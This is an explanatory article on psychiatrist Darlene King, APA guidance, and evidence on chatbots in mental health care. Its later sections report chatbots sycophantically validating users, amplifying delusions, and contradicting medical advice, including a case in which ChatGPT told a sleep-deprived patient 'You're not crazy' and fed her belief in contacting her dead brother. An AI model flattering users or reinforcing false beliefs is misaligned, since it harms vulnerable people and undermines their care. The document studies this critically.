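# Darlene King on AI chatbots, mental health care and delusions

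## Darlene King's work and her role in the American Psychiatric Association

Darlene King is a psychiatrist and assistant professor at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. Since 2023 she has written and spoken about what chatbots can and cannot safely do for psychiatric patients. She earned a degree in mechanical engineering before studying medicine, and she has chaired the American Psychiatric Association (APA) committee on mental health information technology.

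King's public work on AI is limited to a few articles and some teaching sessions and interviews. The APA has a larger record, produced mostly by its staff, trustees and other psychiatrists, so a warning in its name is not necessarily hers. Despite the shared name, she is not part of the research group at King's College London that studies chatbots and psychotic thinking.

### Terms

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a text with likely words. *Are You Ready for Generative AI in Psychiatric Practice?* (Psychiatric News, 2024) gives the example of the sentence "How are [blank] doing today?", for which the model estimates how probable "you", "they" and "we" each are. By repeating such predictions, it can write a whole reply. Generative AI is the wider term for systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. A chatbot is a program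 that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot that runs on a large language model. An AI companion is a chatbot designed as, or treated by its user as, a friend, partner or confidant.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than answer accurately. Developers can go too far in tuning their models to be helpful and positive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot agree excessively with users, even when their statements were deeply flawed, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

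A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations (such as hearing voices that nobody else hears) and disorganized thinking. Engineers also say a model "hallucinates" when it produces false or invented content, but this is unrelated to the psychiatric symptom.

AI psychosis is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. In *Patient-Provider Considerations*, a set of APA slides published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Brooke Trainum (2025) quoted a fuller description by a psychiatric author named Preda. Preda described psychotic symptoms that overlap with mood changes, limited insight, poor judgment and changes in behavior. Reported cases have involved paranoid delusions, grandiose delusions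 and delusions of reference, in which a person takes unrelated events to be messages meant for them. Trainum's slide is headed "AI induced psychosis", which implies that AI causes the symptoms, and much of the argument among psychiatrists is about whether it does. Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere examined 17 reported cases. Their lead author, Hamilton Morrin, told Scientific American, for *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that chatbots often mirror and build on users' beliefs with little or no disagreement.

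### Training and career

King earned her engineering degree at the University of Texas at Austin, according to the biography under her first article on ChatGPT, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Not Yet Ready for Clinical Practice* (2023). She attended medical school at UT Southwestern from 2013 to 2018 and completed her psychiatry residency there from 2018 to 2022, according to her clinical page, UT Southwestern's *Darlene King, M.D*. In 2018–2019 she also trained at the UT Houston School of Biomedical Informatics. Biomedical informatics is the design and use of information systems in health care. She was chief resident in her last year of residency, founded a technology interest group for psychiatry residents, and won the National Institute on Drug Abuse's Start-Up Challenge in 2022.

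She joined the UT Southwestern faculty that same year. She practices general adult psychiatry, including women's mental health, addiction and trauma, and also works at Parkland Health, Dallas's public hospital system. Her 2023 biographies list her as deputy medical information officer there. Her clinical page lists a different title, Behavioral Health Physician Informaticist, but doesn't date the change.

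Her earliest papers, from 2015 to 2017, are on optical imaging of burns and wounds. In 2021 she was lead author of a study of how galectin-3, a marker of inflammation, relates to the severity of depressive symptoms. UT Southwestern lists no trial or patient study of chatbots among her publications. Her standing on that subject comes from her clinical work, her informatics training and her positions at the APA.

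### Her posts at the APA

King's published work with the APA began during her residency, with smartphone apps. She was the third of 16 authors on a paper by Lagan, Torous and colleagues (2021) about a workshop that updated the App Evaluation Model, the APA's ordered set of questions for deciding whether a mental health app suits a particular patient. Her clinical page also lists her as a member of the APA's App Advisor Panel, which helps evaluate such apps.

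The dates of her time as committee chair are less certain. Both of her 2023 articles in Psychiatric News, the APA's newspaper, describe her as chair of the Committee on Mental Health Information Technology. UT Southwestern has two pages titled *Darlene King, M.D*, an academic profile and a clinical page. The academic profile dates the post to 2023–2024, but in July 2026 the clinical page still described her, in the present tense, as chair of the "Mental Health Information Technology and Telepsychiatry Committee".

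The APA had two committees with those subjects. King's dealt with asynchronous technology, meaning tools that do not need doctor and patient to be present at the same time, such as apps, electronic records and AI. The other handled interactive technology such as video and audio appointments, according to the APA's *Committee on Telepsychiatry*. The two had worked closely together since 2022, which may explain the combined name. In July 2025 the APA's Board of Trustees approved a replacement for both, as the committees had suggested. The APA's *Council on Digital Health, Innovation, and Technology* sets the closing of the old committees for the end of the 2026 Annual Meeting, and Psychiatric News (2026) was listing that meeting's sessions on May 16.

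If the APA kept to its timetable, the committee no longer existed when the clinical page still listed King as its chair, so the page is probably out of date. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, chairs the new Council. It is unclear whether King is a member, because the APA's description of the Council doesn't list its members. When the medical news site HCPLive featured her in spring 2026, in *Your Patient's New Therapist Is an AI. Now What?* and *Clinicians Encounter Patient Use of AI for Mental Health*, it gave only her university post. It is safe to say that she became chair by June 2023 and held the post into 2024, but the clinical page is the only evidence that she held it later.

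### What the chair could say on the APA's behalf

According to the APA's *Committee on Mental Health IT*, the committee's charge was to advise the APA's leadership and develop educational tools for members on the technical, regulatory and clinical aspects of the technology, with AI among the named subjects. The APA's *Committee on Mental Health Information Technology* describes the duties in more detail. Committee members were volunteers who served three-year terms, renewable once, and gave about three hours a month. They answered technical questions from colleagues and outsiders, wrote articles and presentations, and helped draft responses to legislation and develop position statements.

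Others help develop the APA's position statements, but its Board of Trustees approves them. In its press releases on AI, the APA quotes its president and its chief executive. The committee's published charge does not give its chair authority to speak for the APA, so King's statements seem best read as those of an expert whom the APA consulted, except where she is plainly reporting its position.

King has written both personal opinion and reports of the APA's advice. Her June 2023 article on ChatGPT, in which she judged that mainstream language models were not yet fit for psychiatric practice, was an opinion piece. It ran under the heading "Viewpoints", and the newspaper also published an opposing view. Her October 2023 article, Psychiatric News' *AI in Psychiatry* (2023), is mostly a report of an APA webinar, and when she wrote that the "APA urges caution" about untested technologies, she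 was passing on the organization's advice.

### The 2023 advisory

That advice came from *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence*, an APA document for members. The APA borrowed the term "augmented intelligence" from the American Medical Association to stress that software should assist human decisions, not replace them. The APA's lawyers and its policy division, rather than King, wrote the advisory, as Psychiatric News reported in *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*. They stated that it was not legal advice and did not set out the APA's position on AI. King's only visible part in it is that the staff referred readers to her June article for more information.

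The staff called AI "a tool, not a therapy" and wrote that chatbots used for psychotherapy, or to guide patients through the health system, had no evidence base for their quality, safety or effectiveness and could do harm. They cited an eating disorders chatbot that had given dieting advice. They also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust whatever a computer produces. Language models had been inventing citations to medical literature, and a physician who relied on a wrong answer could be liable for the result.

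They were concerned about bias because models learn from data that reflect existing disparities between groups of patients, and can carry those disparities into clinical decisions. For instance, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes might fail to allow for an accent or a hearing impairment.

Their strongest recommendation was that clinicians enter no patient data into systems like ChatGPT. The terms of many such services let the company keep and use whatever a person types, so a doctor who pastes in a medical record could violate HIPAA, the federal law that protects health information. A clinic that wants to use AI with patient records needs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the vendor to HIPAA's rules.

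Most of the advisory is about doctors using AI. Patients who talk to a chatbot by themselves get a few sentences, and delusions none.

### Her teaching for the APA

King led the APA's webinar on AI in August 2023 with Khatiya Moon, a psychiatrist on her committee, and Abby Worthen, the APA's deputy director of digital health. Much of the content, as King summarized it in Psychiatric News, matches the advisory, but the presenters paid somewhat more attention to what patients should know. They asked psychiatrists to explain to patients the risks of asking a language model personal health questions, to make clear that these systems are not confidential, and to tell patients whenever AI plays a part in a clinical decision. They also said that companies often do not disclose a model's training data or methods, so clinicians have little means of judging its accuracy or bias, and that psychiatry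 needed its own measures of how well particular models perform.

King's main teaching session is the APA's *Considerations & Guidance for the Use of Generative AI in Psychiatry* (2025), a one-hour talk recorded on April 24, 2024, for which she is the only instructor. The APA began offering the recording on demand in December 2024, charging most viewers a fee, and has offered it free since May 2025. She aimed to explain how developers build generative AI systems and how their choices affect the output, to set out ethical risks and good practice, and to identify what research was still missing.

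According to the APA's summary of the *Considerations & Guidance* slides, King covered four possible uses of AI: scheduling appointments, delivering cognitive behavioral therapy, helping with clinical notes, and digital phenotyping, which means inferring a person's mental state from data that a phone or other device collects. She warned that private data could leak, that attackers could deduce facts about a person from a model's output, and that biased output could harm groups poorly represented in the training data. She urged psychiatrists to treat AI as an aid to their own judgment, comply with HIPAA, and assess digital tools with the APA's app evaluation method. She also called for better oversight and more openness from companies that withhold details of their systems.

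The summary doesn't mention sycophancy, delusions or psychosis. The talk itself may have covered them, but the summary describes the same agenda of privacy, bias and accountability that King had in 2023. The talk is also old for its subject. Psychiatrists can earn education credit from it until May 2028, four years after she gave it, while Torous says he has to update his own talks on AI every 30 days.

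King taught a second session that year, at the APA's 2024 Annual Meeting, with Torous, Charles Nemeroff, John Luo and Keris Myrick. The APA's *Can ChatGPT See My Patient?* (2025), which the five presented, uses the 2023 advice on generative AI and the app evaluation framework to discuss privacy, equity, effectiveness and the limits of appropriate use. The APA's course description does not separate her contribution from theirs.

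### Later APA positions and guidance

In March 2024, the APA's trustees approved an official position statement on augmented intelligence in clinical practice and research. According to Psychiatric News' *Microsoft AI Expert* (2024), the trustees held that AI should add to treatment without replacing clinicians, and that patients should know when it is driving clinical decisions. They wanted AI systems in health care to be labeled as minimal, medium, high or unacceptable risk, and people with experience of mental illness to have a say in their design. They also wanted developers to be liable for injuries that result when their systems don't follow evidence-based practice and standards of care. This call for developer liability significantly added to the 2023 advisory, in which staff had focused on the physician's responsibility.

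King may well have contributed to this statement. Her profile lists her as committee chair in 2023–2024, and the committee's work included helping with such statements. In early 2024, the Psychiatric News article *Artificial Intelligence at APA and on the Hill* reported that "APA expert members" were meeting to develop policy on AI. But neither article names her, and no source shows what, if anything, she contributed.

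*The Future of the Psychiatrist* (Potash, McClanahan and colleagues, 2025) lists King as eighth of 15 authors. It follows up a 2023 APA report on the decade ahead and drew on members of the APA's Council on Healthcare Systems and Financing and outside content experts. The APA's chief executive, Marketa Wills, is a co-author, but the paper is a journal article, not APA policy.

By late 2025 the APA was paying more attention to harm to people who use chatbots on their own. Trainum's slides, dated November 6, 2025, include the description of AI psychosis and a warning that consumers were confiding in chatbots that are not confidential and misusing them for therapy, with harmful results. Trainum recommended a standard "facts label" for AI tools, mandatory clinician involvement where the risk is high, and monitoring of products after they go on sale. King's name is not on the slides.

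The APA's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) then collected responses from more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the US and Canada between January 10 and February 1, 2026. They were almost evenly split on AI-assisted treatment, with 40% saying it was riskier than traditional methods, 38% saying it would make professionals more effective, and the rest unsure. But 86% wanted evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps, and 77% wanted the FDA to clear such apps before use. Four in five were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked training in AI, which King's sessions were meant to provide.

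The new Council has since taken over this work. On the 2026 APA podcast *What Psychiatrists Need to Know About AI with Dr. John Torous*, Torous, the Council's chair, named education, policy and evaluation as its first three priorities. He advised psychiatrists to try the models themselves with invented cases, never with patient data. He also advised them to ask every patient about AI use in a way that invites an honest answer, since some patients keep quiet for fear of hurting their therapist's feelings. He called very long conversations the main risk factor for serious harm. He tells patients to reset a chatbot's memory occasionally, particularly once they pass a thousand messages or notice personal feelings toward it. The trustees have not adopted his advice as a position.

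## Her view of chatbots as clinical tools and as substitutes for therapists

King's June 2023 article in Psychiatric News was about doctors' use of ChatGPT, not patients'. Some psychiatrists were already recommending it for practice and teaching. King agreed that it was "a revolutionary tool with remarkable potential", but she wanted the profession to first address the quality of its information, the privacy of what people type into it, and who is responsible for its errors. As an example of what could go wrong, she cited social media, which people adopted quickly and only later linked to addiction, anxiety and depression.

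### Her three objections

Citing a survey of language models by Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues, King wrote that 16% of the text the models learn from came from books and news articles and 84% from web pages, which ranged from Wikipedia to spam and Reddit posts. A model that learns from unreliable text can repeat its errors and absorb its prejudices, which later steps in development can magnify. She described ChatGPT as, in effect, a way of packaging internet information from before 2021, and thought students had better sources. She suggested that they might get around the problem by giving ChatGPT a passage from a reliable text to summarize.

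King bases this argument on the text used to train a model, and she had no measurements of the model's output. The make-up of that text is a reason to expect errors, but psychiatrists can't use it to estimate how many.

King based her privacy advice on OpenAI's own policy. At the time, the company collected all conversation history and trained its models on it unless users opted out. It might also disclose personal identifiers, location data and login credentials to vendors, affiliates and law enforcement. She therefore advised against using ChatGPT for patient notes or any other patient information until safeguards for health data existed.

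King's argument about accountability drew on a paper by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues. When a computer system makes a mistake, its developer can blame a bug or say the mistake falls within the expected margin of error. But that margin partly results from choices people made while building the system, and they could sometimes have chosen better. Companies that don't disclose their data and training methods make it harder to say who is at fault. King added that a system can influence a doctor's decision just by what it shows or leaves out.

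She concluded that mainstream models were not yet good enough on any of these counts to prevent unforeseen harm. She hoped that regulation could make them more transparent, accurate, accountable and private, as long as it left room for innovation. She wrote that she would praise them when that happened.

### The opposing view

Eight days before King's article, Psychiatric News published the opposing one, *Is It Cheating to Use Chat GPT-4 in the Clinical Practice* (2023), by Steven Hyler, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Columbia University. King's article reads as a reply because its opening paragraphs closely echo Hyler's closing one. Hyler described comparing GPT-4's answers with a reference set of psychiatric questions and answers from the internet. The model was accurate about 70% to 80% of the time, which Hyler took as a sign that it could be a valuable aid.

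Hyler's main concern was whether using it was cheating. Medical practice, unlike exams, allows outside help. In 1983 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer had proposed a standard for diagnosis in which experts follow a patient over time and use all available data. Hyler saw no reason to make trainees rely on memory. The article suggested that patients might well prefer a doctor who used every available tool.

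King and Hyler disagreed less than the label "opposing viewpoint" suggests. Hyler acknowledged that GPT-4 sometimes invents answers and wanted physicians to remain accountable for care. They disagreed about whether a tool that gets a fifth or more of its answers wrong is useful to someone who can check it. Trainees, whom Hyler most wanted to use it, are probably the least able to spot the errors. Hyler imagined a study comparing trainees with and without the technology but did not run one. Some of the test questions may also have been in GPT-4's training data, since they were online. Hyler left out privacy, where King's case was strongest. A doctor who wants help with a patient's notes has to reveal information about the patient, unlike a student looking up the side effects of lithium.

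In *Harnessing AI for Psychiatric Use Requires More Nuanced Discussion* (Psychiatric News, online August 2023, in print September 2023), Declan Grabb, then a psychiatry resident at Northwestern Memorial Hospital, argued that the discussion of AI in psychiatry was too vague. Without naming King or Hyler, Grabb wrote that most physicians arguing for or against language models mentioned only ChatGPT and ignored the differences between its versions. A PubMed search found 854 articles on ChatGPT and 27 on Google's PaLM 2. Results also depend on how the user phrases the question and on settings such as "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Grabb recommended giving the model a role, clear steps and examples of correct answers, and warned that poor performance might be the user's fault.

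This is a fair criticism of King's article, in which she judged "mainstream, large language models" as a group. The criticism is less helpful for deciding whether patients should use these models. A person in distress is unlikely to write a careful prompt, so they may get much worse responses than the best an expert can get from the same model.

### The 2023 review

Later that year King was lead author of a review of generative AI in mental health care, with six co-authors, including Torous. According to its abstract, they wanted psychiatrists to understand a powerful, rapidly changing technology. They explained how it works and what people were using it for, discussed what to consider before using GPT-4 and similar models, and offered initial guidance for the field. They did not test a chatbot or collect patient data.

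The works they marked as important reflect the concerns in her June article. These include the Cooper paper on accountability, a paper on the APA's App Evaluation Model, and an essay by Helen Nissenbaum on "contextual integrity", the idea that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shares information. People expect a doctor to keep what they say private, and they may expect the same of a chatbot whose owner has made no such promise.

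### Which objections still hold

Much of King's objection about information quality no longer applies to newer models. Chatbots can now search the web, so they no longer depend on text from before 2021, and researchers have begun to study their advice directly. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 invented cases, most describing a psychiatric condition. They wrote three versions of each case, from the perspectives of a clinician, a relative and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. They also had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for the same cases, and included discredited treatments such as lobotomy as a check. The models mostly recommended treatments they also rated well, which suggests they were not just naming whatever is most common online.

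When the researchers asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often proposed first choices that they had rated below zero, though usually with conditions attached. Many models gave clinicians advice resembling a colleague's consultation, but gave patients and relatives simpler, more hedged advice. Flathers and colleagues set no correct answers because experts often disagree about treatment, so their audit doesn't measure how often the models are right.

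Each of those tests also used a single message, whereas therapy is a long conversation. *MindEval* (2025) had one language model act as a therapist and another as a patient with a detailed life history. The therapist models struggled on every measure, but they are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

Bias remains a problem. Flathers and colleagues cite earlier research in which models recommended urgent care or mental health services at different rates depending on a patient's demographic group or economic status.

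Health products have partly resolved the privacy objection. In October 2023, King suggested in Psychiatric News that doctors might use AI for notes under a business associate agreement. HCPLive lists Suki AI, Heidi and DeepScribe among the products now available for this. A clinic with such an agreement can therefore do what she advised against in June 2023, although someone still has to check the notes. A patient who confides in an ordinary chatbot has no such agreement, and in April 2026 King was still warning that these conversations are not confidential.

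Her point about accountability has held up best. *MindBenchAI* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025), on which she was the tenth of 31 authors, states that most companies offering "therapy" from a language model say in the fine print that they provide no clinical services, and so do not follow clinical rules. Errors can also be hard to trace. Flathers and colleagues could fix only five of their 41 models to a dated version, and developers can change some of the others without notice. A psychiatrist who wants to know why a chatbot advised a patient to stop a drug may find that the model has since changed. When a patient consults a chatbot alone, no physician is responsible for the answer.

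### Advice from a friend

By 2026 King was talking mainly about such patients. That March she told HCPLive that a person who turns to AI for therapy might as well be asking a friend, whose advice could be bad. HCPLive's editors paraphrased this comparison instead of quoting her.

King told HCPLive in April 2026 that one of her patients had asked ChatGPT, in front of her, what it thought of the medication she was offering. Others send her printouts of their chatbot conversations, which she usually reads and discusses with them. Sometimes the chatbot's answers support her plan, which can help a patient understand and accept it. King was unsure whether AI would mostly add to psychiatric care or disrupt it. "Ideally it would help augment care," she said, but she wanted good evidence on whether it could be safe in new roles.

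The comparison with a friend seems right about responsibility, since a friend may give excellent advice but has no license and no duty to follow up. It probably understates chatbots' knowledge, because few friends could discuss the treatment of 19 conditions. It also makes chatbots look more capable than they are in one respect, because a friend can notice that someone has stopped sleeping, disagree with them, or call a relative, while a chatbot usually has only what the user types. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, described a therapist's job as helping people understand harmful patterns and find alternatives. Chatbots tend to validate what a person is already doing, which Wright said "feels very good" but "is not therapy". Validation is most dangerous when the person's belief is a delusion.

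Users do report bad advice from chatbots. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed surveys of people using AI for mental health support in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*. In one survey, 41% of respondents said a chatbot had given them wrong advice. In a British survey of people who had used AI for mental health support, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 11% said they felt more anxious or depressed afterward. These results are self-reported, and without a comparison group, it's unclear how many would have felt worse without using AI.

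King doesn't seem to have given a separate view of AI companions. The closest she comes is advising clinicians to ask how often patients use AI and to watch for excessive use or reliance on it in place of social support. Dwyer and colleagues go further, describing people who became emotionally dependent on language models or formed harmful one-sided attachments to them. King co-authored that paper with 30 others, so it is weaker evidence of her own opinion than an interview.

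### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of how many AI users turn to it for mental health support vary widely, partly because surveys define such support differently. Bodner and colleagues found estimates from 3% to 70% and settled on about 27%. The average was 19% in polls that verified respondents' identities and 36% in polls that did not or gave no information about verification. They note that bots may be filling in many online surveys.

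A better figure for the United States comes from an early 2026 poll of 1,343 adults by KFF, a health research organization. It found that 16% had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year, according to WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings*. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center figures in Psychiatric Times (2026), so the KFF result implies that roughly a third of chatbot users have done this, close to the 27% estimate. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 13.1% of young people, or more than 5 million, have sought mental health advice from AI, as have 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21.

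In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 35% had patients who used AI as an additional therapist, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. It is harder to tell whether chatbots are replacing human care. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of Americans aged 18 to 49, most people said they would still turn first to family and friends, but roughly one in four AI users reported seeking human counseling less. The sample was not nationally representative.

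### The case for chatbots and the Therabot trial

The best argument for chatbots is that many people who want a therapist can't get one. Waits for mental health care in the United States sometimes last three to six months, HCPLive reported in the article that quotes King. For every available provider there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone, according to the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, framed the question as whether some therapy is better than none, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*, which King and her co-authors cited in their 2023 review. A friend's imperfect advice may well be better than six months without help. But Insel had in mind carefully developed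 chatbots used alongside professionals, and the chatbots most people use are not like that.

Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began building Therabot, a chatbot of the kind Insel described, at Dartmouth in 2019. They trained it on an original dataset based on good practice in psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues, describes a trial with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Therabot or go on a waiting list.

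Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety by 31%, and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. In all three groups, Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list. Participants also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a professional, Dartmouth reported.

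The Therabot trial is real evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms, and King's comparison with a friend's advice understates that evidence. But some of the improvement among Therabot's users might have happened without it. Because the control group was on a waiting list, the trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of attention and of expecting to get better. It did not compare Therabot with a human therapist or with ChatGPT. It also was not a trial for people with psychosis, so it offers little guidance on King's patients with schizophrenia.

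The Therabot result also does not carry over to general chatbots. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth designed Therabot to deliver treatment and studied it in people they had screened, whereas companies build general chatbots for many purposes and tend to make them agreeable. The Dartmouth team wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). They also cautioned that generative AI can become dangerous to someone in crisis if no clinician oversees it.

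*Michael Heinz outlines vision for AI mental health care* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, and that Heinz could not say when or whether it would reach the market. Anyone can already download an app marketed as an AI therapist. Today's general models are far more capable than those of 2019, and one might match or beat Therabot. Researchers would have to run a trial of that model to find out, and the result might not hold once its developer changed it.

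## Whether chatbots cause delusions or reinforce them

In her clearest public statement on this question, King told HCPLive on April 14, 2026 that she had not seen AI directly worsen a patient's symptoms, but that it could reinforce existing beliefs that conflicted with clinical advice. When a person goes to ChatGPT with "something you want to hear", she said, "it can amplify that". The remark about symptoms is the reporter's paraphrase.

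King gave the example of patients who have told her that ChatGPT "has known me for 2 years" and doesn't think they have schizophrenia, but "X, Y or Z instead". She said the psychiatrist then needs to go back over the symptoms and earlier clinical assessments carefully with the patient.

Even after two years of chatting, ChatGPT may lack the information behind the diagnosis, because someone who does not believe they are ill may leave out the voices or suspicions that led to it. Diagnoses are sometimes wrong, and a patient who questions one is not necessarily deluded. King allows for this by reviewing the evidence with the patient instead of dismissing the chatbot. The reporter's word "directly" also leaves room for indirect harm. A chatbot that persuades someone they don't have schizophrenia might lead them to stop their medication, and their symptoms could then get worse even if the chatbot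 never encouraged a delusion. King did not make this argument.

King did not mention delusions, psychosis or sycophancy in her June 2023 Psychiatric News article or in her other 2026 press comment, the comparison with advice from a friend in an HCPLive feature. It was Richard Miller, a psychiatrist in Rhode Island, who said in that feature that patients look for a particular answer and end up with "cherry-picked" information. King does not appear to have commented publicly on AI psychosis or sycophancy by name, so the April interview is nearly the only evidence of her views on this question.

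### How a chatbot could strengthen a false belief

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism that fits King's description. The user often starts by using the chatbot for ordinary work or study and comes to trust it. The conversations then become more personal or philosophical, and the user mentions an unusual idea, perhaps one they would be embarrassed to tell a friend.

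The chatbot generates a plausible continuation of the conversation, so it often answers an excited message about a secret discovery with more excitement. It may agree, elaborate, and invent facts that seem to support the idea. The user becomes more convinced and states the idea more strongly, and the next reply builds on the whole conversation so far. A friend or therapist would probably ask for evidence at some point, but someone alone with a chatbot at night has nobody to do that. If they start avoiding people who disagree with them, they lose the remaining checks on the belief.

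Developers can produce this agreeableness without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. People often like answers that agree with them, so this can favor agreement over accuracy. Features that let a chatbot draw on earlier conversations may make the problem persist from day to day. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which leading models validated users 50% more than humans did. A therapist, by contrast, has to balance support with gentle confrontation, as Carlbring and Andersson (2025) write in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, and going along with a delusion is clinically inappropriate.

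*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, lists four ways a chatbot might be involved in delusions. It might be a catalyst for new symptoms after intense use, an amplifier of early symptoms, a "co-author" that develops a harmful story with the user, or the subject of the delusion. King has spoken only of amplifying. The main dispute is whether chatbots can also be catalysts.

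### The claim that chatbots can set off psychosis

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesized that conversations with generative AI could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His reasoning, according to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, was that the conversations seem realistic and that the technology is so complex that users understand little of it, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. This hypothesis is fairly close to King's view because it concerns people who are already vulnerable. The stronger claim is that a chatbot can set off psychosis in someone with no history of it.

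Much of the early support for the stronger claim came from the press. Morrin and colleagues took all 17 of the cases they analyzed from news articles published from April to June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Scientific American described a typical course, in which the chatbot keeps praising the user's insight until the user believes the two of them are revealing the true nature of reality. The analysis helps show how such conversations go, but journalists look for striking stories and seldom have a full medical history, so a report of "no previous mental illness" may only mean that nobody had diagnosed one.

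The APA's newspaper, *Psychiatric News*, has also gone further, making a claim that King has not. On an APA podcast about the newspaper's 2025 special report, *AI Induced Psychosis*, the hosts described intense use escalating paranoia and, in some cases, leading to acute psychosis in a "small but clearly highly vulnerable group of users".

Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a much more detailed case in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She had diagnoses of depression, generalized anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Each day she took 150 mg of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and 40 mg of methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had worked with language models, though not chatbots, and understood the technology well.

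After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly for everyday questions. She also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was not possible. But it produced a long list of traces of him online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

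Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The doctors withheld methylphenidate, tapered venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions resolved on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. The doctors diagnosed her with unspecified psychosis, with bipolar disorder as a possibility.

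Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, and told it to give her a form of therapy. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She returned to the hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days without persistent delusions.

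Pierre and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that the chatbot had clearly helped Ms. A's first delusions to form, unlike a television that a patient believes is sending messages. They were more doubtful about its role in the second episode, which arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Ms. A was short of sleep and taking a stimulant both times, and she described herself as prone to "magical thinking". By the second episode she had also stopped her antipsychotic. Nobody can tell from her case which of these factors mattered most, or whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

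The idea about her brother also began with her, so even this case, some of the strongest evidence for new-onset psychosis, involves a chatbot amplifying an existing idea. But a belief is a delusion partly because of how firmly the person holds it. If a chatbot helps turn a grieving woman's hope into a fixed conviction, it has arguably helped create a delusion as well as reinforced an idea. King's view may therefore be closer than it sounds to the claim that chatbots cause delusions.

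Another UCSF psychiatrist, Keith Sakata, said in August 2025 that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI". He later took a position nearer to King's, saying that AI may not cause psychosis but can "supercharge vulnerabilities", according to the *Health Journalism Glossary* of AHCJ, a health journalists' association. Carlbring and Andersson are more skeptical that the problem is new. They note that patients in earlier decades believed radio and television were sending them messages, and they see chatbots as continuing that pattern. They accept one difference, that a fluent machine that answers back can seem authoritative or personal. That difference seems large to me, since television broadcasts could not respond to a viewer's particular theory by agreeing with it.

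### Clinical evidence from 2026

Newer case reports include patients whose psychosis had another likely cause or had begun before the heavy chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone he had improved little, and he had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot cannot have started an illness that came first, but it may have helped sustain it. He may also have been using the chatbot more because he was still unwell.

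*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. Drugs had brought on the episode, but the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The case resembles King's schizophrenia example, except that her patients disputed a diagnosis and this man was acutely ill.

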